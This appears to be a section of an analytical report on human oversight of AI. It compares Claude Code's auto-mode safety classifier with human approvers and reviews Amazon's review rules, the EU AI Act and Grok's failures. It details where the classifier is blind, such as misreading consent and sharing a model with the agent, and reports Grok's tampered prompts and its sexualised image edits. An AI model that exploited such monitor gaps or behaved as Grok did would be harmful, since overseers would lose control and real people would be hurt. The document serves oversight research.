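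Testers stopped the dangerous command in 13.6% of sessions. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of the developer decides whether to block each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often both blocked a command and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
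|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the human testers' check to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers stopped 6 of those. If testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

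Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits review fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. In Turan's model of reviewer capacity, the reviewer starts out perfect, but these testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since they may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command.

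The study's main strength is that the researchers knew which commands were dangerous and gave the same ones to people and the classifier. The 13.6% is less certain to apply to ordinary work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may not have known which files mattered. A developer protecting their own company's database would probably be more careful. But every session contained an obviously dangerous command, while a real developer may go weeks without seeing one, and people are more likely to miss rare events. The rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower, but it would have to be more than six times as high to match the classifier's.

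Anthropic was also choosing a default for its own product, and had commercial reasons to prefer auto mode. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. The classifier may also do better on commands written for a test than on an agent's real mistakes. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Even at 30%, the classifier would catch about five times the share that the testers caught. But the 52 included actions that Anthropic employees had refused to approve, so attentive users do catch some dangerous commands.

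### What users approve in ordinary work

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Developers may review plans more carefully because plans come up less often and describe the whole task, while prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for routine commands. The rejection rates don't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans, because a user may reject a plan to get a different design. Anthropic could test this by planting a harmful step in some plans and counting how many users object.

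Users reject 3% of ordinary prompts, which are mostly routine. In the experiment, testers rejected about 5% of dangerous prompts after 50 prompts. If the two groups are comparable, approval is nearly automatic by that point in a session, even for dangerous actions.

Many users had already weakened the permission check. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Traders at Citi could likewise dismiss soft blocks or, in some cases, raise their own limits. For developers who had weakened the check, auto mode replaces little or no review, so it may improve their safety even if a careful person would do better than the classifier.

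Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

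This comparison supports the experiment but is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be about 6 seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7 with auto mode, which would reverse the result. The number of harmful sessions per 10,000 in each mode would be a better measure.

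### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

After a failure linked to AI-assisted code, a company may ask more experienced people to review the next changes. Amazon reportedly did this in March 2026, but denies it.

On 5 March, a fault on Amazon's retail site kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their account information for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as one of four severe incidents on the site in a week. According to the Financial Times, a document for a 10 March meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. As a remedy, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change, according to the newspaper's account as summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior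 engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It told Fortune that senior engineers did not have to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

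Amazon may still have added human review under a more general rule. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. If that applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. A general rule seems the most likely way to reconcile the accounts, but Amazon hasn't published the documents.

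A second approval probably would not have stopped the one incident that Amazon links to AI. A reviewer who consulted the same outdated wiki could have approved the same mistake, though a senior engineer who knew the system might have recognised it. Amazon says it has updated its guidance, which addresses the bad advice more directly than a second approval would. It also says that its systems allowed the engineer's error to affect more than it should have. An engineered control that limits how much of the shop one change can break would help whether the bad advice came from an AI tool or a colleague.

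In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service of Amazon's cloud business. Reports linked the disruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said its new safeguards included a human checkpoint, mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

It is unclear whether any of these reviews reduced repeat failures. Amazon appears not to have published how many severe incidents followed the reset or how many changes its engineers deployed. Four severe incidents in a week was presumably unusual, so some improvement was likely even without the reform. Shoppers again reported trouble with the site and app on Black Friday, but International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026) found no official confirmation. Because the cause isn't known, these reports can't be counted as a repeat failure.

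Some of Amazon's senior engineers have since criticised the kind of oversight that the reported rule would have required. In June, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security said that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard" (quoted in The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He expected people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to start well, but said that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*).

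Brandwine would instead hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and give the agent narrow permissions and automatic limits. These limits could stop harmful actions even when no one is watching. Holding someone responsible may do less on its own, since accountability has had mixed results in experiments on automation bias. Hembree also points out that Amazon sells services for running AI agents, so the company benefits if customers stop approving each step.

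*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes an October memo to Amazon's software engineers. The memo argues that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their work and calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures. By that standard, Amazon should judge the reset by comparing severe incidents per deployment in the 335 systems with those in other systems, before and after the reset began.

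### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports little sign of an increase in bad code at one mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer with AI. If fatigue makes reviewers miss more errors, bad code should increase when a company greatly increases its output. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

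| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total output roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment.

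Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature, which suggests they weren't spending unusual amounts of time on repairs. He et al. interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

This could be consistent with review fatigue if the AI reviewers caught what people missed, if AI wrote code with fewer errors, or if human review had been preventing few reversals to begin with. The company changed too much at once to separate these explanations. Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code, since these pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The company handled the volume mainly by sending fewer changes through detailed human review, so it largely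 avoided having tired people read every change.

Reversals are also a poor measure of serious failures. Suppose one change in 50,000 causes a major outage, and weaker review raises that to one in 10,000. Over 196,000 changes, there would be about 20 outages instead of 4, but the share of changes that developers reversed would barely rise. The study's measures also miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The study is good evidence that weaker review did not cause an obvious rise in everyday errors, but it can't rule out more outages like Amazon's.

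Human review is also becoming less common in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter in AI research and development projects on GitHub. Changes with signs of AI authorship were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. For the accounts that submitted the most, the share reviewed dropped from about 50% to below 30%, although the study identified those accounts by volume, not by AI use.

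*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, and did not find that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with reviews. But the interviews suggest that developers often turn to AI because they already have too much to review, so simply comparing developers who use AI with those who don't could make the tools look less helpful than they are.

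### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Auto mode allows some actions, such as reading files and editing those inside the project, without running the classifier. It relies on code review to catch mistakes in those edits. Most other actions first go through a quick filter that is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. This second check reduces the share of safe actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

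If an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are dangerous, then at these rates the classifier would let through about 1.7 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. After a wrongful block, the agent usually finds another way to proceed. A person with the testers' catch rate would let through 8.6 dangerous actions and have to answer 10,000 prompts. The classifier also ignores most of the permanent approvals that would let an agent run almost anything, which restores the check for users who had effectively switched it off.

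Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier that approves its actions, so that they can't influence its decisions. Human reviewers usually see such explanations, and people tend to agree more with an AI recommendation when it comes with reasons.

The main new risk is that every user depends on the same classifier. A blind spot in it can let the same kind of mistake through for thousands of users until Anthropic finds it, whereas a careless developer endangers only one project. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

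The agent and the classifier are also both Claude models, so they may misunderstand a request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier reduces this risk but can't remove it. Customers could check for shared errors by testing the classifier on dangerous actions from their own systems, labelled by people who know what those systems do.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is then reviewing an agent that has repeatedly tried to do risky things, possibly after hours without approving anything. They may pay more attention because the prompts are unusual, or they may have lost track of the work and approve whatever gets it moving again. Anthropic could test which happens by planting dangerous commands after the switch.

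Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Amazon Web Services gives similar advice in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, which recommends pausing only for high-risk decisions because sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. Fewer prompts give reviewers more time for each decision, but the experiment suggests that this won't be enough, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early on. A more useful prompt might state what a command would delete and whether a backup exists. Someone also has to decide which actions are high-risk, and any they overlook will get no human review.

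A developer can also run an agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system. This is an engineered control, since an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever a person or classifier approves. However, the developer has to configure each new tool, and giving the agent network access weakens the isolation. A sandbox is therefore easiest to use for work that needs little outside access. An agent that has to repair a live system still needs permission to change it.

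## Human oversight in AI law and in companies' responses to failures

Developers who use coding agents can mostly decide for themselves when to approve an action, but legislators have begun to decide this for AI systems that help determine who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment. Some of these rules apply before anything goes wrong, while others, like many of AI companies' promises, follow a public failure.

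### Rules made after harm

Reactive oversight means adding rules and controls after harm has occurred, rather than testing a system and setting its limits beforehand. Its main advantage is the information a failure provides. After the Lion Air crash, engineers no longer had to guess which of the 737 MAX's many parts might fail dangerously, and they could test a repair by recreating the fault. A disaster can also attract money and attention that a warning can't. Hawley warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, but the Army made its main changes only after crews had killed three people.

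A rule written after one failure may do little to prevent the next, or may even contribute to it. Reinforced cockpit doors were a response to hijackers, and one later kept the Germanwings captain out. Some harm is also too serious or too permanent to learn from afterwards. The EDPS cites the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that remedies after the event aren't enough for government algorithms and that some oversight has to happen during design.

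Checks also pile up. Suppose a company has five incidents over several years, and after each one it adds a two-minute check to every software release. At 300 releases a week, staff would spend 50 hours a week on these checks. A manager who removes a check will get the blame if that failure returns, and little credit for the time saved. One solution is to give each new check an expiry date and renew it only if tests with deliberately planted errors show that it catches the kind of error that prompted it.

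### The AI Act's human-oversight article

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is mostly meant to prevent harm. Its most detailed requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 14 sets out how people must be able to oversee systems in both groups.

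The first paragraph requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Putting this duty on the provider makes sense because the person overseeing the system usually can't redesign it. Citi's trader, for example, could not have redesigned the warning window, which showed only 18 of 711 warnings.

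Under the second paragraph, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, so a provider can't use human checks to excuse an inaccurate system.

The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both.

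The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure

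Laws rarely name a psychological bias, so this one shows that legislators knew about the research. But awareness is a weak remedy. In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about automation errors only partly reduced them. The stop button is more useful, as long as stopping is safe. A loan system can pause for a day, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

The bigger weakness is that the provider only has to enable the overseer to do these things. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether they notice errors. A separate article requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This helps, but an organisation could document that it met these requirements even if its reviewer approves everything.

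Article 14's last paragraph adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Requiring separate verification is a good idea because it keeps the second person from simply agreeing with the first. But both compare the same two faces, which the software picked because they look alike, so a false match that fools one reviewer may well fool the other.

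EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two reviewers disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

### Later deadlines and incident reports

Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

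| Requirement | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Human oversight and related duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in the regulated products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |

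Other systems already on the market when the requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could sell the same model for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early, and it could also discourage them from repairing a system thoroughly after a failure, since a major redesign would bring it under the full rules.

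The reporting duty is the most openly reactive part of the Act. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires the provider to report it, normally within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

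The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. This rule is valuable because a company may want to change the software first, which could destroy the evidence. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The duty probably has little practical effect before then. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover reporting, so incidents involving some of the recruitment tools in use in 2028 may never be reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that a consultation on draft reporting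 guidance opened on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the guidance was due.

According to the European Commission, the reports should help to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. They will be less useful for measuring recurrence. Article 73 doesn't require providers to report how many decisions the system made, so regulators can't calculate an incident rate, although adding that number to each report would take little effort. It also doesn't cover near misses, which aviation reporting systems collect in large numbers.

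### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

The EDPS says more than Article 14 about how an organisation should treat its reviewers. It adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to reduce the risks to the people affected.

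In several public systems, working conditions discouraged staff from properly checking automated decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when they didn't match. Many employees processed the notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

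The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who shares the system's bias, or thinks the employer does, is unlikely to correct it.

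The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures, auditing how often they simply follow it, and collecting complaints from the people affected. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the decisions as automated, so that it can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a person sign them.

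These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has shown that following them all produces good oversight. Sterz and colleagues consider the four conditions necessary, and the coding experiment suggests that they aren't sufficient. Anthropic's testers could reject a command, could read it on the screen, were free to refuse it and had no obvious reason to want the damage, yet they approved the dangerous command in 86% of sessions. The EDPS also calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works, which may be its most important recommendation.

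### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green would make that measurement a condition of using an algorithm. Of the 41 policies in the study, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green has two objections to these policies.

One problem with human oversight policies is that people can't do what the policies expect. Organizations can easily avoid restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person to sign off on them. Letting people override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. American judges often overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Policies that demand "meaningful" human involvement don't define it precisely, and they often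 recommend explaining the algorithm's advice, which can make people trust wrong advice more.

The other objection is that people accept bad algorithms because they are promised oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court knew about concerns over errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green considers this contradictory, since the score is useless if it never changes a sentence and can cause the harm the court feared if it does. The court's position is more coherent than that, because a score could change the sentence in a few close cases without determining it in the rest. But the position still depends on judges giving the score the right weight, and the evidence that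 they can is poor.

Green proposes a two-stage process. First, the agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. An accurate algorithm might make routine decisions that follow fixed rules, while decisions that need a lot of individual judgement would stay mainly with people. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would have to test that oversight, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would do the job, and keep monitoring the officials afterwards. Second, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires this kind of approval from its city council for surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however well the oversight worked.

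Some evidence is more favorable to human oversight. Green cites a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This finding weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it strengthens the case for testing each oversight arrangement, since some will evidently work.

A second reply is that many of the experiments test whether people improve an algorithm's ordinary predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. People may be bad at that and still notice an obvious fault, like a risk score attached to the wrong person's file. An agency should therefore test for both abilities, because a reviewer who makes routine predictions slightly worse might be worth keeping to catch the rare gross error.

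Testing also takes time, and the officials who decide without an algorithm in the meantime may be biased or inconsistent. Green rightly answers that an agency can reform its decisions in other ways while it waits, but the delay still postpones the benefits of a good tool. The delay is easiest to justify when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and the proposal is limited to high-stakes decisions.

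### Blaming the nearest person

A human check can protect an organisation even when it protects nobody else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person closest to the failure absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Investigators found that Vasquez had been watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS.

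The US accident investigation board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also found serious faults in Uber's system. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software identified the danger, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked recordings of its drivers.

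Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had broken the company's rules and was partly to blame. But Uber had one person keep watch for long, uneventful stretches, which people are known to do badly, and had removed the engineered control that might have compensated for a lapse.

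Uber's response dealt with more of the causes than the prosecution did. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber drove too few miles afterwards to show whether this worked. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and Uber had driven only a tiny fraction of that distance when it sold the programme in 2020.

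Green finds the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief himself estimated that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so detectives would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to avoid pursuing the wrong person. The chief and the companies that supplied the software knew more about that risk than the detective did, and had more power to reduce it.

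### Other reasons to involve a person

Some people defend human review for reasons other than catching errors. They argue that people should be able to challenge a decision, that someone should have to answer for it, and that the public is entitled to have humans make certain decisions.

The right to challenge a decision has the strongest practical case. A reviewer who checks 500 benefit decisions a day has to find the rare bad one without knowing where to look. In an appeal, the claimant can point to the error, such as a salary belonging to someone with the same name, and supply a document to prove it. An official who does badly at routine checks might therefore do well at deciding appeals. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm continues while they wait, as it does for users of online platforms. An agency could reduce both problems by explaining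 each decision clearly and suspending serious penalties until the appeal ends.

Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but that person doesn't have to be the reviewer. The executive who chose the system, set the workload and decided how much testing to do usually had more control over the outcome. Reviewers should answer for careless decisions only if they had the time and authority to review cases properly.

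The legitimacy argument is partly about dignity. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and individual circumstances call for human judgement, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A reviewer who listens and can change the result may address that concern even if they rarely find a mistake. If the reviewer signs without reading, the concern remains, and the claimant may be worse off for believing that a person considered the case. An agency that involves people for these reasons still needs another way to prevent errors.

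### Grok's three public failures

In 2025 the AI company xAI promised several human checks after an incident. Later failures gave an early indication of how useful the checks were. xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users on the social network X and follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing its existing review process. It promised to add measures to stop employees changing the prompt without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish the prompts so that outsiders could examine them.

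An xAI employee had already changed the prompt without approval in February, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns the company, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After two such changes in three months, it was reasonable to strengthen the review. The most reliable part would be software that blocks publication of a prompt until a second person has approved it.

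In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 pm on 7 July, which had accidentally restored old instructions. Those instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist.

July's failure partly repeated May's. Both times, bad instructions reached the public version of Grok without an adequate check. But in May someone had deliberately changed the prompt, while in July the instructions came in through other code, so a reviewer who looked only at prompt edits could have missed them. Testing the updated chatbot on a few hundred hostile posts before release would have been more likely to expose the problem, whatever its source.

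The monitoring team should have been able to help in either case, because its job was to watch Grok's answers, not the code. xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July, but it didn't disable Grok's replies on X until 3:13 pm, about 16 hours after the update. Even if staff noticed the posts as late as 9 am, they took another six hours to disable the replies. An automatic shut-off, triggered when a filter detects a surge in hateful replies, could have acted within minutes.

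Around the start of 2026, users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexualised poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. X first limited the feature to paying users and then, in mid-January, announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

Unlike the failure in May, this one didn't require anyone to tamper with Grok's instructions. The product allowed users to request these images, and its safeguards didn't stop them, so requiring a second person to approve prompt changes would have made no difference. The monitoring was relevant again, but it didn't lead to a quick stop even though the images were public. xAI would have done better to test the image editor for this obvious misuse before releasing it.

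EU legislators responded to AI-generated sexual images in the same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules. They didn't name Grok, but described an "urgent need" to prohibit systems that generate such images. Since 2 December 2026, companies can't offer AI whose purpose is to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

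The law came after the harm, but it requires providers to have safeguards in place in advance. Its examples include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It doesn't require a person to approve each image. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report. Regulators could test compliance without waiting for another public failure by trying known ways around the safeguards under controlled conditions and recording how many succeed.
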